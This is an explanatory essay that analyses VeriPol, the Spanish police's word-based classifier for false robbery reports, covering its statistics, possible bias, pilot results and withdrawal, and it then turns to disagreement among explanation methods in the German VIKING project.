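The developers first reduced every word to its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "grabbed" and "grabs" both count as "grab". They removed function words, such as articles, and the names of provinces and regions. They then counted how often each remaining lemma and each of 75 grammatical categories, such as common nouns and negations, appeared, and took four measures of length, including the number of sentences.

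Each count entered the data in four versions. For a 200-word report that contains "helmet" twice, they are:

| Version | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of occurrences | 2 |
| Binary | 1 if the word occurs at all, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Logarithm | Natural logarithm of the frequency | 0.69 |
| Ratio | Frequency divided by the length of the report | 0.01 |

This produces thousands of features for 1,122 reports, and a model with so many can easily fit accidents in the data. The team therefore discarded every lemma that occurred in 1% of the reports or fewer. It also discarded lemmas that occurred in nearly every report with little variation. LASSO, a type of regression that selects features, then looked for the weights that minimise

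prediction error + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and it pushes the weights of the less useful features to exactly zero. The team tried 100 values of λ and kept the features of the most accurate model. It then calculated the final weights with ridge logistic regression, which penalises the squares of the weights:

prediction error + λ Σ wᵢ²

Ridge regression makes weights smaller but rarely sets them to zero, and it tends to divide weight among features that rise and fall together. The finished model is

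log-odds of falsehood = 0.1513 + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues take the constant to mean that all reports are initially "presumably true", but its value, a log-odds of 0.1513, corresponds to a 54% probability of falsehood. This discrepancy matters little, because every report also has sentences, nouns and articles that contribute to its score.

### Accuracy on the 2015 reports

The team tested VeriPol by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each report's label after training the model on the other 1,121 reports. With a threshold of 0.5, VeriPol classified 91.5% of the reports correctly. It identified 545 of the 588 false reports and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones, or about one in ten. Wrongly flagged reports most often had probabilities close to 0.5, so the developers recommended that officers adjust the threshold or use the probabilities to rank cases. A support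 vector machine, another type of classifier, reached 90.3% accuracy. For Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, the advantage of ridge regression was that people can easily interpret it.

Two police officers also classified 659 of the reports from the text alone. They matched the labels in 76.0% and 72.6% of cases, against 92.7% for VeriPol. The second officer called roughly four in five reports false, and so identified 97% of the false reports but only 39% of the true ones. VeriPol had the advantage of having been trained on hundreds of other labelled reports before each prediction, whereas the officers had no feedback on how the labeller had classified any report. The officers also could not question the complainant, as they would in a real investigation.

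AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* gives VeriPol's errors as 5 in 100 true complaints and 11 in 100 false ones. The published rates for the 659 reports are close to the reverse, with VeriPol wrongly flagging 11 in 100 true complaints and missing 4 in 100 false ones. These published rates also imply that the sample contained about 383 false reports. A random draw from the 1,122 reports would contain about 345 on average, and almost never as many as 383. The VeriPol paper does not explain the difference.

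### Did the left-out report help choose the features?

Cross-validation gives a valid estimate only if the left-out report was not used to build the model that classifies it. Selecting features is part of building the model, so a careful test would repeat the LASSO step 1,122 times, each time without the report to be predicted.

The paper does not make clear whether the team selected features once or repeated the selection for each test. It describes testing the classifiers "combined with the feature selection procedure", which could mean either. The settings of the rival classifiers suggest a single selection. The support vector machine used a value of 1/160 and the random forest a value of 53, both calculated from a fixed count of 160 selected features. Repeated selection would normally give a slightly different count each time. This evidence is not conclusive, particularly since the published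 table of weights lists only about 130 features.

The error can be large. Suppose someone labels 1,122 reports by tossing a coin and records 5,000 random measurements for each. No classifier can really do better than 50% on such data. But suppose a developer picks the 160 measurements that best match all the labels before leaving any reports out for testing. Each left-out report's label has then already influenced the choice, in favor of measurements that match it. By a rough calculation, a simple classifier that adds up the chosen measurements would appear to be nearly 80% accurate.

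This is not an estimate of VeriPol's error, because words in police reports are not random noise. Many of VeriPol's features are also versions of one another, so fewer independent features could match the labels by chance. The true accuracy may be slightly or much lower than 91.5%. Choosing λ could add a smaller error of the same kind if the team compared the 100 candidates using the accuracy it then reported.

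Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues also applied their method to collections of fake reviews and insincere opinions, and it was more accurate than earlier methods on every collection. On positive hotel reviews, for example, it reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the method that introduced the dataset. But selecting features on all the data would raise the accuracy on every collection, so these results are less reassuring than they look. A better check is to repeat the selection inside each round of cross-validation, or to test the finished model on reports that weren't used to build it.

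### Weights and contributions

The invented classifier in the previous section used the words "helmet", "behind" and "face". VeriPol also uses all three, but it represents each one differently. "Helmet" is a ratio with a weight of 26.93, "behind" is binary with a weight of 0.12, and "face" is a logarithm with a weight of −0.15. Ranking these words by weight would overstate the importance of "helmet". In a 200-word report that contains each word once, "helmet" contributes 26.93/200 = 0.13 to the log-odds and "behind" contributes 0.12, even though the weight of "helmet" is over 200 times as large.

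The table shows what a single mention contributes for some of the most discussed words. A positive contribution raises the probability of falsehood.

| Word | Version | Weight | Contribution in 200 words | Contribution in 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | binary | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| lawyer | binary | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | binary | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| neighbour | binary | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
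| insurance | binary | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| even | ratio | −72.32 | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Chinese | ratio | −52.58 | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| doubt | ratio | −50.20 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| disregard | ratio | 29.91 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| helmet | ratio | 26.93 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| doctor | ratio | −16.75 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

"Even" has the largest weight in the model, but "bus" has more effect on either report. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues warn that weights from different versions of the model are not comparable. Civio nevertheless listed them together, with "bus" at 0.52 and "Chinese" at 52.58, and explained that "the higher the value, the greater the influence".

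The paper is inconsistent about what the developers divided by to calculate the ratios, which affects the ratios' contributions. Its methods section defines the ratio for a single word as the word's frequency divided by "their total number of occurrences", which seems to mean the word's total in all the reports. Later passages treat the ratio as the word's share of one report. The second reading is very likely right. Under the first, each ratio would be the frequency multiplied by a constant, so the two would be perfectly correlated. The developers replaced the ratio with the frequency in such cases, because the frequency is easier to interpret, so no single-word ratios would have remained, but dozens did.

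It is less clear whether "length" includes the function words that the developers removed. If only 100 of the 200 words counted, the ratio for "Chinese" would contribute −0.53 instead of −0.26, more than the binary version. The exact size of these contributions is therefore uncertain even when the weights are known. The paper also does not describe how the developers adjusted the logarithmic formula for absent words. They must have done so, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 does not exist.

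Several words appear in more than one version, and a reader has to add the versions' contributions to get each word's full effect. One mention of "Chinese" in a 200-word report lowers the log-odds by 0.37 + 0.26 = 0.63. "Back" (the body part) has three versions, with weights of 0.12, 0.14 and 7.74.

A weight also describes a feature's effect when the other features stay the same. The model includes "policy", "company" and "contract", which are likely to occur in the same reports as "insurance". If the developers had left those words out, "insurance" would probably have a different weight. LASSO may also keep one of two nearly interchangeable words and drop the other, so a word's absence from the table does not prove that the word was unrelated to the labels. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues give no margins of error for the weights, and another sample of reports might well have produced a different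 list.

### Words that stand for something else

Some of the weights have surprising signs. "Doubt" lowers the probability of falsehood because in these reports it occurs in the phrase "without any doubt". VeriPol scores single words, so a future report that used the word "doubt" to say the complainant was unsure of the attacker's face would get the same reduction.

"Disregard" has even less to do with the robbery. It comes from a standard sentence about the legal consequences of making a statement in disregard of the truth, which Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues note is in all the reports. One "disregard" makes up a larger share of a short report than of a long one, so its ratio mainly measures length. It adds 0.15 to the log-odds of a 200-word report and 0.05 to those of a 600-word one. The false reports in the data did tend to be shorter, but an officer who sees "disregard" highlighted as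 a sign of lying is looking at the police's own standard wording and could not guess from the highlight that the report's length was the reason.

Other features are grammatical. Civio lists "barely" as a word with a weight of 0.19, but in the paper this weight belongs to a class of conjunctions, with the Spanish *apenas* as the example. Negations have a ratio weight of 28.60, so four of them in a 200-word report contribute 0.57, more than the combined contribution of one mention each of "helmet", "behind" and "iPhone". The paper's examples include statements that the complainant was not injured and did not go to a medical facility. An officer would have good reason to write both in a true report if the victim was unhurt.

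A display that highlighted words in such a report would probably draw attention to "helmet" and "iPhone". An accurate explanation would have to include the four uses of "not", the length of the sentences and the number of articles. Average sentence length can matter more than most words. The ratio of sentences to words has a weight of 6.86, so an average of 10 words per sentence contributes 0.69 and an average of 20 contributes 0.34.

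### "Chinese" and "dark-skinned"

"Chinese" counts towards truth in two versions. So does a word that the paper translates as "brunette/dark-skinned", with a binary weight of −0.10. Suppose two 200-word reports describe the same kind of robbery and differ only in that the first calls the attacker Chinese and the second calls him blond, a word with no weight in the model. If the second report has a 60% probability of being false, the first has 44%. With a threshold of 0.5, VeriPol would flag only the second. "Dark-skinned" in place of "blond" would lower the probability from 60% to 58%.

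Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues group "dark-skinned" with "beard", "thin", "hair" and other words that describe a person, and conclude that detailed descriptions are a sign of truth. That may be how "dark-skinned" got its weight. But VeriPol gives credit for particular words that were common enough in 2015 to pass the filters, not for how detailed a description is. A complainant who describes a scar or a foreign accent may be just as precise and get no credit for it.

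The paper explains how "plate", "taken" and "doubt" occur in the reports, but not "Chinese", which might describe attackers, victims, shops or restaurants. The weight would favour Chinese complainants if the word mostly described victims, whereas accusations against Chinese people would get less scrutiny than others if it mostly described attackers. Civio asked the researchers for the original Spanish words and did not receive them. "Black" has the opposite sign, with a weight of 0.10 towards falsehood, and the researchers take it to refer to clothes. If the underlying lemma is *negro*, it would also match a description of a black attacker.

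None of this proves that anyone involved was prejudiced. A linear model can acquire such a weight just because one type of report was more common among those labelled true, though the effect on the complainant is the same. The developers removed the names of provinces because they were worried about bias, so removing words for ethnicity and skin colour would have been an obvious further step. Other words could still have acted as substitutes, as with the banned words in the Dutch undermining models, but the published weights at least let anyone who looked see the problem.

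### From weights to lying

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that true and false reports differ in the type of attack, the grammar and the amount of detail. They report that liars tend to invent an attacker who comes from behind or wears a helmet, concentrate on the stolen goods and use many negations, while honest victims describe the struggle, the attacker's appearance and the people they turned to for help. Most of this is a fair description of which features correlate with the labels in this sample. The claim about how people lie, however, requires that lying caused the differences, and they could have several other causes.

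Some of the weights may reflect the type of robbery. "Neck", "chain" and "pendant" count towards truth, and the researchers connect them with thefts of jewellery. "Helmet" and "shoulder" count towards falsehood and suggest a different crime, such as a bag snatched by someone on a motorcycle. The model may have learned which kinds of robbery people most often invent, without learning anything about how liars talk. That could still help the police set priorities, but a genuine victim whose robber wore a helmet would start at a disadvantage however she told her story.

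The selection of cases could produce the same pattern even if liars and honest people did not differ. If the true reports came from closed cases, as Scientific American and Martínez Garay describe, the police had found evidence that those robberies took place. Such evidence is easier to find when the victim saw a face, noted a number plate or had a neighbour as a witness. According to Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, more than 81% of registered robbery cases in 2015 remained open. Genuine robberies by attackers whom nobody could identify would mostly be among these, and so missing from the "true" group. The words "plate", "neighbour" and "beard" would then indicate a robbery that the police can solve.

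Another difficulty is that the complainants did not write the reports. Martínez Garay objects that VeriPol analyses the story the police officer writes, and adds that officers write in a rather stereotyped way. An officer who suspects a lie may write less, or may ask about the attacker's face and record each "could not see" in the answer. VeriPol would then be detecting the officer's suspicion. When the Valencia team raised this, the police replied that they knew of the problem and that an officer always made the final decision. The objection applies most strongly to the claims about grammar. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues interpret frequent personal pronouns as a more personal way of telling the story, but the officer largely chose the pronouns and the sentence length.

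The labeller's own beliefs may also have shaped the weights. If the officer thought that real victims remember details, vague reports would more often have been labelled "false", and the model would have learned to link vagueness with false reports. Two other officers matched only about three quarters of the labels in a test. They should have matched more if the labels had rested on beliefs that most experienced officers share, so the test is some evidence against that possibility. The labels could still reflect one person's particular criteria. Martínez Garay also points out that the false reports do not include lies good enough to fool an experienced officer, so at best the weights describe lies that the police recognised.

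The researchers' interpretation of the weights shows how easily a story can be fitted to a list of words. They count "Grand", from the Samsung Galaxy Grand, among the expensive phones that appear in false reports and point to insurance fraud. But "Grand" has a weight of −0.37 in their table, which counts towards truth, as they correctly state a few pages earlier. Words for mountain bikes and gold chains, which are also worth insuring, count towards truth too. In their conclusions, the researchers suggest that untruthful texts in general contain more words, just after reporting that false robbery reports are shorter.

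VeriPol's developers removed province names because the share of robbery reports that the police identified as false ranged from 0% to 20% between urban areas, a difference that experts attributed to the skill and priorities of the police rather than the honesty of residents. The filter for rare words also removed many accidental patterns. But even without the word "Málaga", the remaining features can still reflect the habits of officers there. The most successful police department had 154 proven false reports in 2015, enough to account for a quarter of the 588 in the sample, though the paper does not give the origin of those 588. If that department's officers had a favourite phrase, the phrase would predict falsehood. Testing VeriPol by leaving out one police station at a time, instead of one report, would show how much it depends on such habits.

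To help separate the rival explanations, researchers could compare true and false reports of the same kind of robbery, such as those with an attacker in a helmet. Recordings of the complainants would show whether the negations and short sentences came from them or from the officers. For the true reports, researchers would need robberies confirmed by evidence that does not depend on the victim's description, such as video of the attack.

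## How VeriPol was used and why it was withdrawn

### The pilot in Murcia and Málaga

The Spanish National Police first tried VeriPol on live cases in June 2017, for one working week in Murcia and the next in Málaga. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report that two officers who were experts in false reports and in VeriPol went to each city, installed the program, gave a short course and supervised the work. Four police departments took part in Murcia and six in Málaga. VeriPol scored every new robbery report and every robbery case from 2017 that was still open. Officers then questioned complainants whose reports had a high probability of being false, and closed a case as false only if the complainant confessed.

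The paper gives 25 of these cases in Murcia and 39 in Málaga in its text, but 31 and 49 in its table. The success ratios, which divide confessions by complainants questioned, are 81.58% and 84.78%. Only 31 for Murcia and 39 for Málaga produce these ratios with a whole number of complainants, 38 and 46 respectively. That would make 70 confessions from 84 people, or 83.3%. The published overall figure of 83.54% is the average of the two ratios weighted by 31 and 49, so it probably uses a wrong count for Málaga. The correction barely changes the percentage, but it remains unclear whether 64, 70 or 80 people confessed.

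In earlier years, the police had closed an average of 3.33 false robbery cases in Murcia and 12.14 in Málaga each June. They closed far more in each city in a single week of the pilot. But the pilot also covered open cases from the previous five months, a backlog that the police could clear only once. Visiting experts and extra interviews might have raised the number of confessions even without VeriPol. To measure the program's contribution, the police could have sent similar experts to comparable stations and let them choose whom to question by reading the reports.

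### What a confession proves

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat 83.54% as a lower bound on VeriPol's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, because some liars may not have confessed. The figure is a lower bound only if nobody confessed falsely, and their own literature review cites studies of false confessions. A robbery victim who is called back to the station and finds that the police doubt her may decide that confessing is the quickest way to end the matter, especially if she doesn't expect to get her phone back.

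Based on the reconstructed counts, the precision was 95% if all 70 confessions were true and 10 of the other 14 people had also lied. It was 75% if 7 of the 70 people who confessed were real victims and the other 14 had told the truth.

The lower bound also assumes that the police questioned everyone VeriPol flagged. Martínez Garay points out that the paper does not give the number of reports flagged or scored. If officers questioned only the flagged complainants they already found suspicious, the ratio reflects their judgement as well as VeriPol's classifications. They may also have pressed complainants harder because they knew about the flag.

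A fairer test would have included some complainants whom VeriPol had not flagged, without telling interviewers who had been flagged. If most of the unflagged complainants had also confessed, the flag would have added little. The pilot provides no information about false reports that VeriPol missed.

The police relied on confessions outside the pilot as well. A source at the interior ministry told AlgorithmWatch that the police record a complaint as false only once the complainant admits it, so false complaints that nobody admits to are counted as genuine. The official number of false reports therefore depends partly on how many people the police question and how insistently.

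### How many flags are right

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of reports that really are false:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On the 2015 data, VeriPol flagged 92.7% of false reports (its sensitivity) and did not flag 90.3% of true reports (its specificity). The table applies these figures to 10,000 reports at two base rates from the paper.

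| | 3.98% of reports false | 57.68% of reports false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 398 | 5,768 |
| True reports | 9,602 | 4,232 |
| False reports flagged | 369 | 5,346 |
| True reports flagged | 935 | 412 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 93% |

Both columns assume that VeriPol is as accurate on new reports as it was in the developers' test, which may overstate its accuracy. Even under this assumption, about seven in ten flagged complainants are telling the truth at the lower rate.

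The lower rate is the share of Spanish robbery reports that the police officially proved false in 2015. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues think the real share could be much higher, because 81.25% of registered robbery cases had not been closed. The higher rate comes from the police department most successful at exposing false reports. If detection rates differ between cities because of police skill and priorities, as the researchers' experts believed, that department's rate should be closest to the real share.

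Martínez Garay objects that an unsolved robbery may just be hard to solve, since many take only a moment and the victim has never seen the attacker before. The national rate of false reports would reach 57.68% only if about two thirds of the unclosed cases were invented. The figure also comes from the most extreme of many departments, where 154 reports were proven false, which implies a total of only 267. That department may have had an unusual local problem, or it may have been unusually good at getting confessions, including false ones. The real national rate is probably above 3.98%, because some liars are never caught, but the paper's evidence for a rate near 57.68% is very weak.

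### Identical word scores at both base rates

VeriPol's training data were 52% false, so its probabilities are too high wherever false reports are much rarer. A standard correction for a logistic classifier changes the constant and leaves every word's weight alone. For a base rate b, it is

corrected log-odds = log-odds + ln[b / (1 − b)] − ln[588 / 534]

where 588 and 534 are the numbers of false and true reports in the training data. The correction subtracts 3.28 from the log-odds at a base rate of 3.98% and adds 0.21 at 57.68%.

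If VeriPol gives a 90% probability of falsehood to a 200-word report that mentions a lawyer and a helmet, the correction changes that probability to 25% at the lower base rate and 92% at the higher one. These figures are correct only if VeriPol's probabilities were accurate on the training data and true and false reports still look the way they did in 2015. At both base rates, "lawyer" still contributes 0.43 to the log-odds and "helmet" 0.13.

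An officer who saw only the highlighted words could not tell the two situations apart. The explanation would be completely faithful in both, but in one of them, three out of four complainants with such a score would be honest.

### VeriPol in daily use

After the national launch in 2018, an investigator could run VeriPol on a complaint by pressing a button in the police's reporting system, and the program returned a percentage. The officer who first took the complaint did not run it. According to Martínez Garay, no protocol set out when to use VeriPol or what percentage should lead to action. Investigators received the complaint in any case. If they thought it was probably false, because of VeriPol or their own impression, they called the complainant back for another interview.

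The police said they had trained 670 officers, who were to train their colleagues. The course mainly covered the second interview, including the need to stay polite because the complainant might be innocent. The police told the Valencia team that they would rather miss some false reports than leave a real victim without protection. This policy was sensible but fits badly with the belief that more than half of complainants are lying.

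By October 2020, the police had run VeriPol on about 84,000 complaints, according to ministry figures given to AlgorithmWatch. In 2019, the only full year in those figures, the police analysed 49,702 reports and opened 2,338 cases for faking a crime, or 4.7%. They did not base these decisions on VeriPol alone. The National Police recorded only 29,357 violent robberies that year, so many of the analysed reports must have concerned pickpocketing or other thefts. The developers had published test results only for robbery reports.

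A ministry source also said that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. Based on the published error rates, it would flag nearly one in ten at a threshold of 0.5, even if every complainant told the truth. The reported figure may be lower because officers used a higher threshold, VeriPol behaved differently on new reports, or the source confused flags with confirmed cases.

If the published error rates held in 2019 and the 2,338 cases were the only false reports, VeriPol wrongly flagged about 4,600 true reports. If 57.68% of the reports were false, it correctly flagged more than 26,000, and the police confirmed fewer than one in ten of them. Martínez Garay concludes that either false reports are rare or VeriPol misses most of them. The published figures could also mean that officers did not follow up many correct flags, since interviews take time and nobody had to act on the result.

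By 2022, use of VeriPol had fallen sharply. The police told the Valencia team that they had analysed 3,762 reports with it by October and found 511 false reports of violent robbery. They explained that the 511 were all the false reports they had found by any means, and that they could not tell whether officers had used VeriPol in those cases, so no success rate can be calculated from these two numbers. Civio nevertheless presents the 511 as a subset of the 3,762, which would be 14%.

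VeriPol declined partly because it was not maintained. The developers had let the police use it for free but wanted payment for monitoring and updating it, and the two sides had not yet signed an agreement in late 2022. The police had added about a thousand new reports during the first year and none since. They no longer encouraged officers to use the program, because the goods that thieves take change over the years, which might have made VeriPol less reliable. Officers interviewed by AlgorithmWatch also complained of poor training, and some found the program inaccurate.

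### Fewer false reports, for several possible reasons

The developers hoped that publicity about VeriPol would discourage people from inventing robberies. In the pilot, finding more false reports counted as success, but in 2019 the police presented a 40% fall in detected false reports as a likely sign of deterrence. Either a rise or a fall in detected false reports could therefore look like success.

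According to police figures reproduced by Martínez Garay, false reports of violent robbery had already fallen from 1,685 in 2015 to 1,259 in 2017, the year before VeriPol's launch. There were 1,212 in 2019. The steepest drop, to 640, came in 2020, when Spain was under lockdown for part of the year. The police said they could not be sure that VeriPol had caused any of the decline.

A change in the law may have contributed. Since 2015, Spanish police have generally kept reports with no known suspect instead of sending them to a judge. Faking a crime is an offence only if the report sets off judicial proceedings, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held that a report that never reaches a judge does not. Most people who invent an unknown robber therefore no longer risk a conviction for this offence, and officers have less reason to establish that they lied. Martínez Garay suggests this only as a possible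 explanation, but the change would reduce the number of recorded false reports even if people invented as many robberies as before.

### What word scores would have added

The police told the Valencia team that an unexpected result from VeriPol could lead officers to notice details they had overlooked, but a percentage doesn't identify any details. With word scores, an officer could have seen that "helmet" had raised the probability and asked the complainant where the motorcycle had gone. The same highlight could have done harm if the officer had taken the helmet as a sign of lying and gone into the interview looking for an admission.

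Without explanations of VeriPol's classifications, officers formed their own theories. One told AlgorithmWatch that the word "pocketknife" could be enough for VeriPol to classify a report as true. The published list of weights does not include this word, so the officer was wrong unless the thousand reports added later changed the list. If so, a display of word scores would have corrected the officer's mistake.

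Information about reliability would have been more useful still. Varona (2024), in *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial en el sistema de justicia penal*, describes how prosecutors in Catalonia used to challenge almost any prison leave if RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk posed by prisoners, rated the prisoner a medium or high risk. The rating came without any information about the tool's many false alarms. VeriPol's percentage also lacked information about false alarms. Telling officers that most flagged complainants would be honest at the official base rate of false reports would have helped them decide how to treat a complainant more than any highlighted word.

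Word scores would have been useful to the complainant mainly because an officer wrote her report. According to AlgorithmWatch, part of the VeriPol training taught officers to write in a way the software could process. Suppose the officer's 200-word text gets a 60% probability of falsehood and would get 46% without its four negations, one of which is "was not injured". If the complainant could see this, she could object that she was never asked about injuries, or that she had said something more precise. She would still need a witness or a recording to prove that the robbery happened.

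A single explanation could not have shown her whether VeriPol treated people like her unfairly. Martínez Garay warns that the program may have made more mistakes with people who speak little Spanish or who express themselves differently from most complainants in the training data. The police translated complaints made in other languages into Spanish before scoring them. Detecting this bias requires comparing error rates between groups, and the Valencia team found no sign that anyone had done so.

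### Evading VeriPol with the published list

According to its abstract, the VeriPol paper gives insight into "how to get away with false reporting", and the published weights make this easy to work out. Someone inventing a robbery could add that she had just got off a bus, that a man with a beard was waiting on the landing, and that a neighbour heard her scream. The words "bus", "beard", "landing" and "neighbour" together lower the log-odds of falsehood by 1.48. Ignoring small changes in the length-dependent features, this reduces a report's probability of falsehood from 80% to 48%, just below the 50% threshold.

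Fooling VeriPol this way would be harder in practice. The officer chooses the final wording and might leave out the bus. The paper lists the words only in English translation, and Civio had only that translation when it turned part of the list into an online game. The thousand reports added after the launch may also have changed the weights. The police can also check the invented details by talking to the neighbour or looking at the cameras on the bus, so a liar who follows the list may fool VeriPol but be easier for a detective to catch.

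Evasion would also make the remaining flags less reliable. At the official base rate of 3.98%, if half the liars VeriPol would have caught evaded it by changing their stories, the share of correct flags would fall from 28% to 16%. The number of honest people flagged would stay the same, because they would have no reason to study the list.

This is a valid argument against publishing the exact weights of a detector still in use, but it does not justify withholding how often police use the detector, how many reports it flags or how often it is wrong. Those figures would not help anyone write a false report that the detector would miss.

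### The transparency dispute and the end of VeriPol

In February 2023, Civio asked the interior ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications and use cases, and the ministry refused. Civio complained to Spain's Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which ordered the ministry in October 2023 to hand over the information. The ministry sent links to press releases about the launch and a prize the research had won, but withheld even basic figures. Anyone could already read the weights in the 2018 paper, so the refusal did little to prevent evasion.

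The Valencia review also covers RisCanvi and a police tool for assessing domestic violence risk, and it found VeriPol the least transparent of the three. Martínez Garay could draw only tentative conclusions about VeriPol's accuracy and possible discrimination because outsiders had no data to test it with.

In December 2024, Civio asked which police stations had used VeriPol, how many reports they had processed each year and what share VeriPol had marked as false. The ministry replied that the police had stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024 and refused to provide the data. Civio complained to the council again, and that complaint was still pending when Civio reported the withdrawal in 2025.

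The ministry said it dropped VeriPol because the tool lacked validity in judicial proceedings. This is a strange reason to give after six years, because the police had always described VeriPol as a non-binding aid. If a case reached court, the evidence would have been the confession, not VeriPol's percentage. The ministry may have meant that a flag could not justify the interview that produced the confession, but it did not elaborate.

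There had been other pressures on VeriPol. Varona reports that Amnesty International had commissioned the Valencia review, which was officially presented on 1 October 2024, 20 days before the police stopped using VeriPol. The EU had published its AI Act that July, with stricter requirements for lie detectors. The timing suggests that the review played a part, but the police had already cut their use of VeriPol by about nine tenths by November 2022, when the research for the review ended (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*, the review's English edition). By then, the police also had no agreement to update VeriPol and had not evaluated how well it worked in ordinary police stations.

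## Why explanation methods disagreed in the German VIKING project

VeriPol's weights gave each word's exact contribution to a score, but developers of a neural classifier have to choose a method for estimating these contributions. Researchers in the German VIKING project tried several methods on the same classifier and got very different scores for the words of a single text.

### Police partners but no police data

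VIKING ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and studied how police could use AI responsibly. According to *VIKING*, an account of the project by its coordinator, the University of Konstanz, courts can admit AI results only if they are traceable and legally verifiable. A team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich handled text classification, while other partners worked on face recognition, speaker recognition and object detection.

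The text team planned its work with four police partners, according to its final report, Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz für polizeiliche Anwendungen* (2025). They were the Federal Criminal Police Office, the state criminal police offices of North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg, and the Munich police headquarters. The partners described their investigations and problems but supplied no texts, labelled or unlabelled. The team then listed about 30 public datasets. Most concerned hate speech on social media, which other researchers had studied thoroughly and which the partners did not monitor.

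As a substitute, the team used press releases that German police forces publish on the website Presseportal. Team members Maoro and Geierhos explain in *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (2025) that the team downloaded 405,560 press releases and three annotators labelled 758 of them by hand. A press release could have more than one of the four labels. "Danger to life and limb" covered any violence against other people, and "other" covered crimes such as theft and fraud. The categories were broad partly because the annotators had no police training.

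The team trained a German neural language model on 70% of the press releases and tested it on the other 227. The table gives its precision, its recall (the share of texts with a label that the classifier finds, called sensitivity in the case of VeriPol) and its F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Label | Press releases with the label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
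|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 414 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Weapons | 142 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Danger to life and limb | 238 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Other | 289 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

In the test set, the classifier missed about 2 of 115 press releases about drugs and 20 of 74 about violence. The drug result is less impressive than it looks because press officers usually name the drug when they write about a drug arrest, so a list of keywords might have done nearly as well. Dealers' chats and officers' notes are less explicit. Drugs were also the subject of more than half of the labelled press releases. If only one text in 20 concerned drugs, the same error rates would mean that about 85% of the texts flagged for drugs were flagged correctly, and this estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. The team regarded the press releases as stand-ins that a police force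 would have to replace with its own texts.

### Three sets of scores for "drugs"

The team tried several methods, including SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, saliency and DeepLIFT. Saliency scores each token by its gradient. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a baseline and passes the differences back to the tokens.

Universität der Bundeswehr München illustrates the results with one press release and the label "drugs". Green marks tokens that raised the output, red marks tokens that lowered it, and stronger colours mean larger scores. The three methods shown gave very different scores, so the team asked which explanation to choose for a given text and model.

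As the example of "phone" and "insurance" showed, methods can give different scores because they measure different things, so the disagreement does not mean that the classifier was wrong about the press release or that any of the methods had a programming error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats disagreement as informative only between methods that share a baseline, a path from the baseline to the text, a way of valuing partial texts and a set of altered texts. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output number and divide the text into the same units. Either condition could easily fail in a case like VIKING's, because one method might explain the probability and another the log-odds, and LIME usually scores whole words while gradient methods score tokens.

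An easy label may make disagreement more likely. A press release about a drug arrest often contains several words that would each be enough for the classifier to assign the label. Deletion gives each of them a score near zero, like "gun" and "pistol" in the earlier example, while Shapley values divide the credit among them. The gradients of the probability are also tiny when it is close to 1, so small differences can decide the ranking. This is a conjecture about VIKING's press release, which the team could have tested by deleting all the drug words together.

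### How often methods disagree elsewhere

One press release cannot show how common the problem is. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applied six methods to a neural classifier of news topics and compared the 11 words that each method scored highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, since two lists of the same words in slightly different orders can score zero. But the methods also disagreed on the order of all the words. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, LIME's agreement with other methods was 0.4 to 0.6 and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

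The same researchers asked 25 data scientists, engineers and academics to compare pairs of explanations from a model that predicts reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they preferred Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option. Their preference does not show that Kernel SHAP was more faithful, so a police force that chose a method by popularity would not know whether it was the more faithful one.

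Comparing only the top words can make explanation methods appear to agree more. *PLEX* (2025) introduced a new explanation method and compared it with LIME on an emotion classifier. The two methods gave the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about half. A police display that highlighted one word would hide most of this disagreement.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared five methods on a classifier that sorts medical abstracts into types of disease. They took each method's 20 highest-scoring tokens and measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

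J(A, B) = number of tokens in both lists / number of tokens in either list

The average overlap was 0.27. At that level, two lists of 20 different tokens share eight or nine. Two random lists from a 200-token abstract would share about two, so the methods agreed much more than expected by chance, but more than half of the tokens in one explanation were missing from another.

Overlap fell to 0.17 for the vague category "general pathological conditions", where the classifier found only 6% of the abstracts. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest that disagreement between explanations could warn users of an unreliable prediction. Such a warning would be useful to police, but the researchers compared the methods on just one abstract per category. VIKING's example is also evidence against the idea, because the methods diverged on the label that the classifier recognized best. Methods can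 also agree on a word that is a poor reason for the prediction. For an abstract in the category of nervous system diseases, the only token in all five lists was "flap", a surgical term.

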